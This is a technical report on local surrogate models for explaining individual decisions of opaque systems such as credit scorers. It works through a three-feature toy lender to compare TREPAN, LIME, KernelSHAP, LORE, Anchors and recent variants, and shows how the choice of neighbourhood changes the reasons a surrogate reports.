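# Local surrogates for complex decision systems and the attribution of reasons

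## What a local surrogate is and why one is built

A local surrogate is a simple model that imitates a complex decision system on cases resembling one particular case. Researchers in machine learning build surrogates to explain single decisions, for example why a bank refused an applicant or why a hospital's software rated a patient as high-risk. The surrogate has few enough parts that a person can read them as considerations for or against the complex system's decision.

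### Decision systems that nobody can read

In this report, a decision system is a function that takes a description of a case and returns a recommendation, such as "approve" or "refuse". Both a one-page scorecard and a neural network with a billion adjustable numbers fit this definition. The target system is the one whose recommendations somebody wants explained.

Lending shows how large these functions have become. *Your Spending Needs Attention* (Braithwaite, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2025) describes nuFormer, a model used by the digital bank Nubank. It joins a 330-million-parameter transformer (the type of neural network behind modern language models), which processes a customer's raw transactions, to a second network that processes 291 tabular features such as credit bureau scores. The combined model estimates whether the customer will be 65 days late on a payment six months later, and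 Nubank uses this estimate in credit decisions for more than 100 million people. *PRAGMA* (Ostroukhov, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2026) describes a comparable family of models from the bank Revolut, with 10 million to 1 billion parameters, and applies them to credit scoring, fraud detection and other tasks.

If Nubank gave a refused applicant all 330 million numbers in its model, the disclosure would be nearly complete, but the applicant would still not know the reason for the refusal. *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks* (Craven, 1996), a doctoral thesis, explains why. A single weight is easy to understand, since it fixes how strongly one unit of the network acts on another, but even the networks of the 1990s had hundreds or thousands of weights. The effect of one input can also depend on the values of the others, or even reverse, so there may be no single "effect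 of income" to look up. The units between input and output often match no concept that a loan officer would recognise. A familiar concept may be spread over many units, each of which also plays a part in other concepts. The program code would not explain the refusal either, because it describes the same multiplications and additions for every applicant.

Judges and doctors who use an unexplained risk score may not know what it already takes into account. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) describes COMPAS, a commercial product that American courts use to predict re-arrest. Its formula is a trade secret with more than 130 input factors, but the seriousness of the current charge is not one of them. Judges are supposed to consider that themselves, but Rudin suspects that many do not know it is missing. Similarly, a doctor cannot tell whether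 an unexplained score already reflects what they have just seen at the bedside. Publishing the formula would not be enough. *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union about a refused mobile phone contract, states that merely communicating an algorithm is not a sufficiently intelligible explanation.

### A small loan example

The definitions are easier to check with a toy example. A lender's system takes three yes/no facts about an applicant, in a fixed order: steady income, low debt, and guarantor. It approves applicants who have a steady income and at least one of the other two. Of the eight possible cases, it approves three.

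| Steady income | Low debt | Guarantor | Recommendation | |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | approve | applicant B |
| yes | yes | no | approve | applicant A |
| yes | no | yes | approve | |
| yes | no | no | refuse | |
| no | yes | yes | refuse | |
| no | yes | no | refuse | |
| no | no | yes | refuse | |
| no | no | no | refuse | |

The reader can see the rule, but whoever builds a surrogate can only submit cases and observe the recommendations. With eight cases, the builder could try every one and record the results in a table. For nuFormer's 291 tabular features, that table would need about 4 × 10^87 rows even if each feature were only a yes or no.

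### What makes a model a surrogate

An ordinary credit model is trained on records of who borrowed and who repaid. A surrogate's builder instead collects cases, runs them through the target system, and fits a simple model to the system's outputs. Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues (2021), in *On the overlooked issue of defining explanation objectives for local-surrogate explainers*, name linear models, decision trees and rules as the usual choices. If the target wrongly refuses reliable borrowers, a good surrogate does too. Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, therefore insists on assessing a surrogate's match to its target separately from its accuracy about the world.

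A global surrogate is meant to match the target everywhere. For the lender, "approve whenever income is steady" is a passable global surrogate because it matches the lender's system in seven of the eight cases, failing only for the applicant with a steady income, high debt and no guarantor. A local surrogate is meant to match the target only in a neighbourhood, which is a set or distribution of inputs similar to the case at hand. If applicant A's neighbourhood consists of A and the three cases that differ from A in a single fact, the rule "approve when income is steady and debt is low" matches the lender's system on all four.

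*A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (Guidotti, 2018) treats these two aims, explaining the model as a whole and explaining a single outcome, as separate problems. Someone auditing a lender for discrimination may need an explanation of the whole model, while Applicant A mostly wants the outcome explained.

A simple model can also approximate a complex system more easily in a small region than everywhere at once. *Understanding surrogate explanations* (Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a target whose boundary between "yes" and "no" winds across a plane. A straight line can closely follow a short stretch of this boundary, but not all of it. A simple model that fails as a global surrogate may therefore succeed as a local one, though it is of little use if the stretch is very short.

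Four terms are needed to judge a surrogate:

- **Fidelity** is agreement between the outputs of surrogate and target over a stated neighbourhood.
- **Faithfulness** is agreement between the reasons a surrogate displays and what drives the target's output.
- **Complexity** is the size of a surrogate, such as its number of non-zero weights, rules or tree levels.
- **Coverage** is how large a range of inputs the surrogate is meant to hold for.

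A surrogate's fidelity depends on the neighbourhood over which it is measured. The two-condition rule for applicant A agrees with the system on all four cases in its neighbourhood, but on only seven of the full eight. It refuses the applicant who has a steady income and a guarantor but high debt, while the system approves them.

Fidelity also does not guarantee faithfulness, as applicant B shows. All three facts favour B. If any one of them changed, the lender's system would still approve B, unless the change was to income. The surrogate "approve whenever income is steady" is therefore correct for B and for all three of B's nearest neighbours, which is perfect fidelity. Yet the system would have refused B if B had lacked both low debt and a guarantor, and the surrogate includes neither fact.

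High local fidelity is a sign that a surrogate represents the target's outputs well, but it is much weaker evidence that the surrogate captures the target's reasons. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), a study of when open language models can stand in for closed ones, found that matching predictions did not imply matching attributions, which are accounts of which parts of the input mattered. Papers do not always make this distinction. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026), for example, takes high local fidelity as a sign that an explanation is a trustworthy representation of the target's local behaviour.

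### Two kinds of model that are not surrogates

Some models are simple enough to read directly, and these need no surrogate because the readable model makes the decision itself. *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (Weld, 2018) describes one that predicts a patient's risk of dying from pneumonia by adding up separate contributions from age, medical history and so on. Anyone inspecting it could see that a history of asthma lowered the predicted risk, probably because asthma patients had received prompt and aggressive treatment. The model would therefore have underrated the danger to an asthmatic without such care. A doctor who notices this can set the asthma term to zero and so change the actual decisions, whereas editing a surrogate would not change the system it imitates.

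Rudin thinks that high-stakes decisions should rest on interpretable models. She argues that simple models usually predict about as well as complex ones when the data have meaningful, well-prepared features. Her main example is a three-rule model that uses only age and number of past crimes and is as accurate as COMPAS.

Two recent results in lending favour complex models, but neither refutes Rudin's argument. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026) reports that TabPFN-3, a large pre-trained network, gave the best average results for predicting both default and the size of the loss, without any tuning, against carefully tuned ensembles of decision trees. Braithwaite and colleagues' nuFormer improved on their bank's own tree ensemble by 1.25 percent on a standard measure of how well a score ranks defaulters above other borrowers, about three times the gain of a typical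 successful update. But Rudin counts tree ensembles as complex models too, so neither comparison tests a complex model against a simple one. nuFormer's gain also came from raw transaction histories, not the well-prepared features Rudin has in mind. These results do explain why lenders keep adopting systems that nobody can read, and surrogates are built for people who have to work with those systems.

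A compressed copy is also easy to confuse with a surrogate, because engineers make it in much the same way, by training a smaller model on a larger one's outputs. Its purpose is different, though. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) wanted to replace a group of networks that was too cumbersome and needed too much computation to serve large numbers of users. Their copy needs less computation but is still a neural network, and an applicant would learn no more from its weights than from the original's.

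### From TREPAN to local methods

Psychologists had fitted simple formulas to the verdicts of human judges well before anyone tried the same on neural networks. Serious work on networks began in the late 1980s under the name "rule extraction". Craven's thesis describes an early method, which Saito and Nakano published in 1988, as a search through possible if-then rules. Each yes/no feature can appear in a rule as a yes, as a no, or not at all, so *n* features allow 3^*n* rules, which is 27 for the toy lender and about 3.5 billion for a system with twenty features. Saito and Nakano made the search manageable by limiting the length of the rules. Other researchers took the network apart, wrote rules for each unit, and combined them. Craven calls this the "local" approach, so in the literature of the 1990s the word refers to parts of a network, not to neighbourhoods of cases.

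Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, treated the task as one of learning instead. Their algorithm, TREPAN, grows a decision tree (a flowchart of questions ending in a classification) from the network's own answers:

1. TREPAN runs the training examples through the network and labels each with the network's output, discarding the true answer.
2. It picks the point in the tree where further growth could most improve fidelity. The score for each point is the share of cases that reach it, multiplied by the share of those on which tree and network differ.
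3. It chooses a question for that point after considering at least 1,000 cases. If the training data hold too few, TREPAN generates new ones that fit the answers given so far, and obtains their labels from the network.
4. It stops when the remaining branches are almost pure, or when the tree reaches a size limit. Craven and Shavlik set the limit at 15 questions.

To see how the score in step 2 works, suppose a partly grown tree for the toy lender tests only income and approves everyone whose income is steady. Half of the eight cases reach the "yes" branch, and the tree is wrong on a quarter of those, so the branch scores 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/8. The "no" branch scores zero because the lender refuses everyone there, so TREPAN would extend the "yes" branch. TREPAN can also test whether at least *m* of *n* conditions hold. Here, testing for "at least one of low debt and guarantor" completes the rule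 in a single step.

Craven and Shavlik tested TREPAN on four data sets and compared it with C4.5, a standard algorithm that learns a tree directly from the data without using a network.

| Data set | Network accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | TREPAN fidelity | Questions in tree, C4.5 / TREPAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% | 17.5 / 11.8 |
| DNA promoters | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% | 11.2 / 9.2 |
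| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% | 155.0 / 10.0 |
| Congressional votes | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% | 20.1 / 11.2 |

TREPAN's trees were more accurate than the directly learned trees in every row, so imitating a good network produced a better readable model than learning from the data directly. The row for promoters (stretches of DNA where the reading of a gene begins) is the only one where the tree matched the truth more often than it matched the network. The tree and the network disagreed on one example in seven, and in a good share of those cases the tree was right. Such cases don't make the tree a worse predictor, but each is an error in its account of the network.

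The evidence that TREPAN's trees are readable is weaker. Craven and Shavlik considered comprehensibility too hard to measure directly, so they measured tree size instead. Counting questions also makes TREPAN's trees look smaller, because one of its questions may contain several conditions. Measured by the number of conditions, its trees for heart disease and promoters were larger than C4.5's.

TREPAN only needs to query a network, so it can work on other opaque systems too. *A Survey on the Explainability of Supervised Machine Learning* (2020) describes later tree-extraction methods, such as ANN-DT and DecText, which also began with neural networks but apply to any black box. All of these methods describe the whole system. Craven had already noted that people in some fields only need individual classifications explained, and from 2016 that became the main line of work. LIME, which fits a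 small weighted model around a single input, appeared that year. KernelSHAP, LORE and several others followed within three years. Poyiadzi and colleagues found that these methods share a procedure but differ widely in the neighbourhoods they use.

Craven and Shavlik limited the size of TREPAN's trees because some networks might need a very large tree for high fidelity, and a very large tree is no easier to read than a network. Later methods face the same conflict between fidelity and readability. Rudin argues that an explanation completely faithful to the original would be the original, so nobody would need both. Local surrogates reduce the conflict by covering only part of the system's behavior. Two conditions were enough to match the lender's system around applicant A, but only on four cases. Around applicant B, a single condition matched every answer but left out half of the rule.

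## How a local surrogate is built

The rules given so far for applicants A and B came from looking at a table with eight rows. A builder who faces hundreds of features needs a procedure that works without looking. Poyiadzi and colleagues reduce it to two stages, making a dataset of neighbours and training a simple model on it. Spelled out, the builder does the following:

1. Choose the case whose recommendation needs explaining.
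2. Generate similar inputs, usually by changing some of the case's features at random.
3. Submit each input to the target system and record the output.
4. Give each input a weight, larger for inputs closer to the case. (Some methods skip this step.)
5. Fit a simple model to the recorded outputs, so that errors on heavily weighted inputs cost more.
6. Read the parts of the simple model, such as its weights or conditions, as the explanation.

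Like TREPAN, the procedure needs only the target's outputs, so it works on any kind of system.

### LIME

The best-known version is LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* They define the explanation of a case *x* as the simple model that solves

ξ(*x*) = argmin over *g* in *G* of [ L(*f*, *g*, π_x) + Ω(*g*) ]

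where

L(*f*, *g*, π_x) = Σ π_x(*z*) · (*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z′*))²

The symbols mean the following:

- *f* is the target system, and *f*(*z*) is its output for input *z*: a probability, or simply 1 for "approve" and 0 for "refuse".
- *G* is a family of simple models, such as all linear models, and *g* is one member of it.
- *z* is a generated neighbour in the format that the target accepts, and *z′* is the same neighbour in a format that people can read. The sum runs over all the neighbours.
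- π_x(*z*) is the closeness weight. Ribeiro and colleagues use exp(−D(*x*, *z*)²/σ²), where D is a distance and σ sets how quickly the weight falls off.
- Ω(*g*) is a penalty for complexity.

LIME selects the simple model that minimizes the sum of the weighted squared disagreements and the penalty. Squaring makes missing the target's output by 0.5 count four times as much as missing it by 0.25.

The difference between *z* and *z′* matters because complex systems often use features that a reader can't interpret. A text classifier may turn each word into a long list of numbers. LIME instead describes a text by a string of ones and zeros, one digit per word, where 1 means the word is present. For images, each digit stands for a patch of similar pixels. The case being explained is all ones. To make a neighbour, LIME randomly chooses how many ones to keep and which, deletes the other words or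 greys out the other patches, and submits the result to the target.

This choice of readable features limits what the surrogate can express. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". No set of patches explains that label, because the tone covers the whole picture.

LIME usually limits the surrogate to *K* non-zero weights by setting Ω(*g*) to zero if the surrogate has at most *K* and to infinity if it has more. Trying every set of *K* features would take too long, so LIME selects them with Lasso, a form of regression that penalizes the total size of the weights and so pushes weak ones to exactly zero. It then refits the surrogate on the selected features by ordinary weighted least squares. The builder sets *K* in advance, and Ribeiro and colleagues mostly used 10 in their experiments.

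The LIME paper describes a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94 percent accuracy. For one message, LIME's highest-weighted words included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22 percent of the training messages, and 99 percent of those were in the atheism group.

Ribeiro and colleagues also checked whether LIME finds the features that a target uses. They trained logistic regressions and decision trees that used no more than ten words for any review, so they knew the right answer, and LIME recovered over 90 percent of those words on average. The result is encouraging, but these targets were about as simple as the surrogates, whereas a large neural network has no such list of ten words to recover.

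### The loan example by hand

The toy lender's eight cases need no sampling, and the facts are already readable. We start with the simplest settings, with equal weights for all cases and no limit on the number of features.

The eight rows contain every combination of the three facts exactly once. In such a balanced table, each fact's least-squares weight equals the average output when the fact is present minus the average output when it is absent.

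| Fact | Approved with it | Approved without it | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady income | 3 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0.75 |
| Low debt | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 0.25 |
| Guarantor | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 0.25 |

The intercept (the surrogate's output for someone with none of the three facts) follows from the averages. The lender approves 3 of 8 applicants, or 0.375, and a least-squares fit must have the same average. Each fact holds for half of the applicants, so the weights contribute (0.75 + 0.25 + 0.25)/2 = 0.625 on average. The intercept is therefore 0.375 − 0.625 = −0.25, and the surrogate is

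*g* = −0.25 + 0.75 × steady income + 0.25 × low debt + 0.25 × guarantor

Applicant A has a steady income and low debt but no guarantor, so the surrogate predicts −0.25 + 0.75 + 0.25 = 0.75. The lender's actual output is 1.

| Steady income | Low debt | Guarantor | Target | Surrogate | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | 1 | 1.00 | 0 |
| yes | yes | no (applicant A) | 1 | 0.75 | 0.0625 |
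| yes | no | yes | 1 | 0.75 | 0.0625 |
| yes | no | no | 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| no | yes | yes | 0 | 0.25 | 0.0625 |
| no | yes | no | 0 | 0.00 | 0 |
| no | no | yes | 0 | 0.00 | 0 |
| no | no | no | 0 | −0.25 | 0.0625 |

The squared errors add up to 0.5. Always predicting the average, 0.375, would give a total of 1.875. R-squared, the share of the variation in the target's outputs that the surrogate accounts for, is therefore 1 − 0.5/1.875, or about 0.73.

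No other linear model fits these eight cases better. A guarantor changes the lender's decision only if the applicant has a steady income and high debt, but a linear model must add the same amount, here 0.25, for every applicant with a guarantor. The largest error is for the applicant with a steady income, high debt and no guarantor, whom the lender refuses and the surrogate scores at 0.5.

Weighting applicants by their closeness to A changes the surrogate. Suppose an applicant's weight halves with each fact on which they differ from A. (LIME's formula does this if D² counts the differing facts and σ² is about 1.44.) A then has weight 1, the three nearest neighbours 1/2, the next three 1/4, and the applicant who differs on everything 1/8. The surrogate's weights become 0.78 for steady income, 0.44 for low debt and 0.22 for a guarantor, with an intercept of −0.37, and its prediction for A rises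 to 0.85. Low debt gains most because A has no guarantor, and among applicants without one the lender approves only those with low debt. If the builder also sets *K* to 2, the guarantor drops out of the explanation.

### KernelSHAP

A's score is 0.85, not 1, so the weights don't fully account for the decision. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, showed how to close this gap by keeping the regression but changing its components. Their method, KernelSHAP, yields Shapley values, which are used in game theory to divide a team's winnings. Each player gets the average of what they add across every order in which the players could join. Here the players are A's three facts and the winnings are the lender's output.

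The calculation needs an output for an applicant who is only partly known. The lender's system accepts only complete applications, so the builder fills in the unknown facts from other applicants and averages the results. If all eight applicants are equally likely, the averages are:

| What is known about A | Average output |
|---|---|
| nothing | 0.375 |
| steady income | 0.75 |
| low debt | 0.5 |
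| no guarantor | 0.25 |
| steady income, low debt | 1 |
| steady income, no guarantor | 0.5 |
| low debt, no guarantor | 0.5 |
| everything | 1 |

The three facts could become known in six orders. Steady income comes first in two of them and raises the average by 0.375 each time. In one order it comes just after low debt and adds 0.5, and in another just after the missing guarantor and adds 0.25. In the remaining two it comes last and adds 0.5 each time. These add up to 2.5, and dividing by six gives 0.417 for steady income. The same calculation gives 0.292 for low debt and −0.083 for having no guarantor. Together the three make 0.625, the difference between the average applicant's 0.375 and A's 1.

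Lundberg and Lee proved that a weighted linear regression on this table gives the same numbers. For *M* features, a row in which *s* of them are known gets the weight

(*M* − 1) / [ C(*M*, *s*) · *s* · (*M* − *s*) ]

where C(*M*, *s*) is the number of ways to choose *s* features from *M*. With three features, each row with one or two known facts gets 1/3. For the top and bottom rows the formula divides by zero, and the infinite weight forces the surrogate to match them exactly. In practice, software such as *shapr* (2025) can replace infinity with a large constant like a million.

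The linear surrogate for the eight cases can be put on the same scale, because Lundberg and Lee show that with independent features, the Shapley value of a fact in a linear model is its weight times its distance from the average. For A, this gives 0.375 for steady income, 0.125 for low debt and −0.125 for the missing guarantor. Together, these contributions bring A only to 0.75. KernelSHAP also distributes the remaining 0.25, two thirds of it to low debt.

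KernelSHAP has no complexity penalty, so it assigns every feature a number. Its advantage is a uniqueness theorem. Lundberg and Lee require three properties: the attributions must add up to the output (local accuracy), an absent feature must get zero (missingness), and a feature's attribution must not fall if the target changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before in every context (consistency). Among methods that add up one number per feature, only Shapley values satisfy all three. LIME's closeness weights are chosen by rule of thumb and violate local accuracy, consistency or both.

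KernelSHAP is also local in an unusual sense. With ten features, it gives a row with one or nine known facts 70 times as much weight as a row with five. LIME would give the row with one known fact very little weight, because an applicant who shares a single fact with A is hardly similar to A. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) found that replacing LIME's weights with the Shapley weights significantly changes how a regression divides non-linear effects among the features. Poyiadzi and colleagues ran both methods with default settings on one prediction about a person's income and got conflicting explanations.

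The theorem leaves open what it means for a fact to be unknown. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) lists several definitions. The builder can fill in unknown facts from the whole population or only from people who share the known facts. These two methods agree only if the features are independent of one another, and income and debt rarely are. The builder can also fill in unknown facts from a single reference person. If that person has none of the three facts, A's steady income and low debt get 0.5 each and the missing guarantor gets zero, though neither A nor the lender's rule has changed. Lundberg and Lee's computations usually assume independent features, and one optional shortcut assumes a linear target so that the builder can fill in average values. For the toy lender, the average value for the guarantor would be one half, though a real applicant either has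 a guarantor or does not.

The number of rows doubles with each added feature, so for large systems KernelSHAP uses only a sample of them, which adds a further approximation. Poyiadzi and colleagues doubt that it is clear, after all these simplifications, how the published numbers compare with true Shapley values.

### LORE

An additive model gives each fact one number, and "approve if at least one of two conditions holds" does not fit into such numbers. Guidotti, Pedreschi and colleagues (2018), in *Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems*, use a small decision tree instead. Their method, LORE, also generates neighbours differently. Random changes to a case can produce a thousand neighbours that nearly all get the same decision, and a tree trained on them would learn little about where the decision flips. LORE therefore breeds its neighbours with a genetic algorithm:

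1. It starts with many copies of the case.
2. It swaps feature values between some copies and replaces others with random values drawn from the data.
3. It scores each result. A candidate earns one point if the target gives the desired decision and up to one more for closeness to the case, and it loses a point if it is identical to the case.
4. It keeps the high scorers and repeats the cycle, ten times in the experiments.

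LORE runs this once to find neighbours with the same decision as the case and once to find neighbours with the opposite decision, then trains a tree on equal numbers of both. The explanation has two parts. The first is a rule made up of the conditions on the case's path through the tree. The second is the set of paths to the opposite decision that would require the fewest changes to the case.

Guidotti and colleagues illustrate this with a 22-year-old clerk who has an income of 800 and is refused a loan. His path through the tree leads to refusal for clerks aged 25 or under with an income of 900 or less. Four other paths end in approval. Two of them require a single change, either an income above 900 or a different job. The other two require a higher age and another change, so LORE discards them.

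For applicant A, a suitable tree splits on income, then debt, then whether there is a guarantor. A's rule is "approve if income is steady and debt is low", and either losing the income or taking on high debt would flip the decision. But if all eight cases count equally, a tree that splits on the guarantor second is just as good. With that tree, A's rule would be "approve if income is steady, there is no guarantor and debt is low", which makes the lack of a guarantor look like a point in A's favour.

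Guidotti and colleagues tested LORE on three data sets about income, re-arrest and German credit, with random forests, support vector machines and neural networks as targets. The tree gave the same decision as the target for the case being explained 96 percent of the time. Its average fidelity score was 0.993, but they measured this on the same neighbours they had used to train it. The suggested changes, which an applicant is more likely to act on than the rule, were much less reliable. When they altered a case just enough to flip the tree's decision, the target agreed with the tree only 59 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for the best of four simpler ways to choose neighbours. LORE places the altered case only just past the tree's threshold, so a small error in the threshold can mean that the suggested change doesn't flip the target's decision.

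LORE assumes the builder can query the target as often as needed and knows the range of values each feature can take. It handles yes/no decisions on tabular data and does not need the target's training data.

### Anchors

Another weakness of linear surrogates is that a reader cannot tell which other inputs the explanation covers. In the review "This movie is not bad", LIME gives "not" a positive weight, and a reader might carry this over to a review that contains "not good". Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, who invented LIME, raised this problem themselves. Their *Anchors* (2018) therefore returns a single if-then rule that specifies which inputs it applies to. *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (2026), a survey, points out that Anchors builds this rule without fitting a surrogate model. The rule still predicts the system's output on the inputs it applies to, as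 a surrogate would, but makes no prediction about any others.

The method relies on two quantities, both measured over a chosen distribution of altered inputs:

- **Precision** is the probability that an input satisfying the rule gets the same output as the original case.
- **Coverage** is the probability that an input satisfies the rule.

An anchor is a rule that the case satisfies and whose precision reaches a threshold, which Ribeiro and colleagues set at 95 percent. When several rules qualify, they prefer the one with the greatest coverage.

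The search for applicant A starts from an empty rule. It applies to all eight applicants, three of whom get A's decision, so its precision is 3/8. The search then tests rules with one condition. "Steady income" has a precision of 3/4, "low debt" 2/4 and "no guarantor" 1/4, so the search keeps "steady income". Adding "no guarantor" lowers the precision to 1/2, but adding "low debt" raises it to 1, and the search stops. The anchor is "if steady income and low debt, then approve", with a coverage of 2/8. Dropping either condition lowers the precision, so these two facts also form a sufficient reason, a minimal set of facts that fixes the output.

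For a large system, precision has to be estimated from samples. Anchors concentrates its queries on the leading candidate rules until the samples distinguish them, and accepts a rule once its precision is above the threshold with high confidence. Adding conditions one at a time to a single rule can also make a poor early choice permanent, so the full method keeps ten candidate rules at each step.

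One of the models that Ribeiro and colleagues explained predicts whether loans on the website Lending Club will go bad. An anchor for one applicant was a single condition, a FICO credit score of 649 or less. For an applicant with a middling score, anchoring the prediction of a good loan took a second condition, a loan of between $5,400 and $10,000. Across three such models, the average anchor covered 17 to 29 percent of new applicants. For models that predict re-arrest, the figure was 1 to 7 percent.

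Anchors get long when the case is near the target's decision boundary. For one man whom a model gave a 57 percent chance of earning more than $50,000, the anchor needed nine conditions, including country, race, age and occupation. Such a rule applies to almost no one else, and Ribeiro and colleagues concede that LIME may be more informative in such cases. Guidotti and colleagues add that someone must divide continuous features such as income into bands before using Anchors, whereas the cut-off points in a tree are set automatically as it is built.

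### Recent changes to the recipe

Recent work mostly keeps the six steps and replaces one or two. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* replaces the linear model with a neural decision tree. It samples and weights neighbours as LIME does, trains an ordinary decision tree on them, and converts the tree into a small neural network in which each yes/no split becomes a gradual transition. It then adjusts all the splits together to reduce the weighted squared error. The target in every test was a neural network with four hidden layers. Fidelity here is R-squared over the neighbours. Stability is how similar the explanations of one case remain when the sampling is repeated, with a maximum of 1.

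| Data set | Fidelity, linear | Fidelity, ordinary tree | Fidelity, neural tree | Stability, linear | Stability, neural tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast Cancer | 0.527 | 0.686 | 0.785 | 0.997 | 0.991 |
| Iris | 0.554 | 0.777 | 0.860 | 0.994 | 0.943 |
| Wine | 0.321 | 0.395 | 0.518 | 0.999 | 0.998 |
| Digits | 0.243 | 0.440 | 0.577 | 0.980 | 0.816 |
| Covertype | 0.362 | 0.556 | 0.632 | 0.984 | 0.931 |
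| California Housing | 0.297 | 0.890 | 0.960 | 0.999 | 0.973 |
| Diabetes | 0.886 | 0.562 | 0.920 | 0.999 | 0.998 |
| Ames Housing | 0.865 | 0.506 | 0.713 | 0.998 | 0.990 |

The neural tree had the highest fidelity on seven of the eight data sets, and the linear surrogate did on Ames Housing. The low scores in the linear column are a reason for caution about standard LIME, which on six of the eight data sets accounted for slightly more than half of the variation in the target's outputs at best, and sometimes much less. The paper argues that the neural tree's lower stability reflects its greater flexibility and may even help to find a better explanation. But an applicant who receives one explanation cannot tell whether it came from a good run. The neural tree is also harder to read than it looks. One can still trace a path through it, but because the splits are gradual, the other branches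 also contribute to the output.

*ReasonX* (2026) changes the last step instead. It trains an ordinary decision tree on random neighbours, then lets the user run logical queries on the tree rather than giving a fixed list as the explanation.

Sampling is harder when the target is a language model, because deleting words at random leaves broken sentences unlike anything the target normally receives. *LIME-LLM* (2026) has a second language model write fluent variations of the text instead. Long inputs also have too many words to treat each one as a feature, so *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) removes whole sentences from a prompt, which leaves 15 to 24 features. Because 24 sentences still allow nearly 17 million combinations, the method samples some of them and fits a weighted Lasso regression.

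Sentences are too coarse for a lawyer who wants to know which words in a contract settled an answer. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Focus-LIME*, describe a 6,000-word contract and a question about which state's law governs it. Plain LIME with 1,000 neighbours would have to estimate six times as many weights as it has data points. Focus-LIME gets around this with a proxy, a smaller and cheaper language model:

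1. The method splits the document into paragraphs and runs LIME on the proxy to score them.
2. It keeps the highest-scoring paragraphs, splits them into sentences and scores those in the same way, until the remaining text is short enough.
3. It then queries the target. Each word in the remaining text stays or goes with a probability of one half, and the rest of the document stays unchanged.
4. It fits the usual weighted linear model, with weights only for the words that varied.

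Liu and colleagues tested the method on yes/no questions about contracts and scientific papers, with GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3 as targets. They deleted the words that each explanation ranked highest and measured how far the probability of the target's original answer fell. For GPT-4o on contracts, deleting the top 10 words from Focus-LIME lowered that probability by 0.22, and deleting the top 100 lowered it by 0.75. Plain LIME scored zero, and so did explaining the proxy alone with 10,000 neighbours. A version without the proxy did about as well as Focus-LIME but needed many more queries to the target. The gain therefore comes from narrowing the text, and the proxy only reduces the number of queries needed to do this.

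Liu and colleagues also compared the highlighted words with passages that legal experts had marked as evidence. A list of words twice as long as the marked passage contained 91 percent of it. This shows that the method can find the relevant clause, but a lawyer's view of what matters is not evidence of what drove the model's answer. The deletion test is better evidence, but it does not cover words that the proxy discards. Those words never vary, so they get no weight, and the explanation would omit any discarded passage that the target relied on.

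## Which inputs count as similar

Every local surrogate, including Focus-LIME, can only give weight to features that vary among the neighbouring inputs. The surrogate's weights describe how the target system's output changes across the chosen neighbourhood, so a different neighbourhood can give different reasons for the same decision.

### The loan example refitted

Over all eight applicants, the linear surrogate gave steady income a weight of 0.75 and gave low debt and a guarantor 0.25 each. Suppose the builder keeps only applicant A and the three applicants who differ from A in one fact.

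| Steady income | Low debt | Guarantor | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | no (applicant A) | 1 |
| no | yes | no | 0 |
| yes | no | no | 0 |
| yes | yes | yes | 1 |

Losing the steady income lowers the output from 1 to 0, so steady income gets a weight of 1. Low debt gets 1 for the same reason. Adding a guarantor changes nothing, so its weight is 0. With an intercept of −1, the surrogate matches all four cases exactly.

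We learn little about the lender's rule from the exact match, because a linear surrogate for three facts has four adjustable numbers, which can be set to match four cases of this kind whatever rule the lender uses.

Both sets of weights are correct, but they measure different things. The eight-case weights average each fact's effect over all combinations of the other facts, and a guarantor changes the decision in one combination out of four. The four-case weights show what would happen to A if one fact changed and the others stayed the same. A loan officer could truthfully tell A that a guarantor sometimes helps applicants but would have made no difference in A's case.

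### Distance and kernel width

The builder can also choose something in between, as in the earlier fit that halved an applicant's weight for each fact on which they differ from A. Other values of this factor, *r*, give other results:

| *r* | Steady income | Low debt | Guarantor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (all applicants equal) | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1/2 | 0.78 | 0.44 | 0.22 |
| 1/4 | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.16 |
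| 1/10 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.08 |
| approaching 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The number of differing facts is called the Hamming distance. Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026) use it in *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* to define a family of neighbourhoods in which the probability of an input is proportional to exp(−σ × Hamming distance). When σ is zero, all inputs are equally probable, and the user raises σ to make the explanation more local. The corresponding setting in LIME is the kernel width, the σ in its closeness formula, but raising it makes the explanation less local.

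For numerical features such as income, the usual choice is Euclidean (straight-line) distance, which depends on the units. Suppose applicant B earns €1,000 more than applicant A, applicant C has missed three more payments than A, and the three are otherwise identical. If income is measured in euros, B is 1,000 away from A and C is 3 away, so C is closer. If income is measured in thousands of euros, B is only 1 away, so B is closer. Dividing each feature by its spread in the data removes the units, but then the distance between two applicants depends on who else applied.

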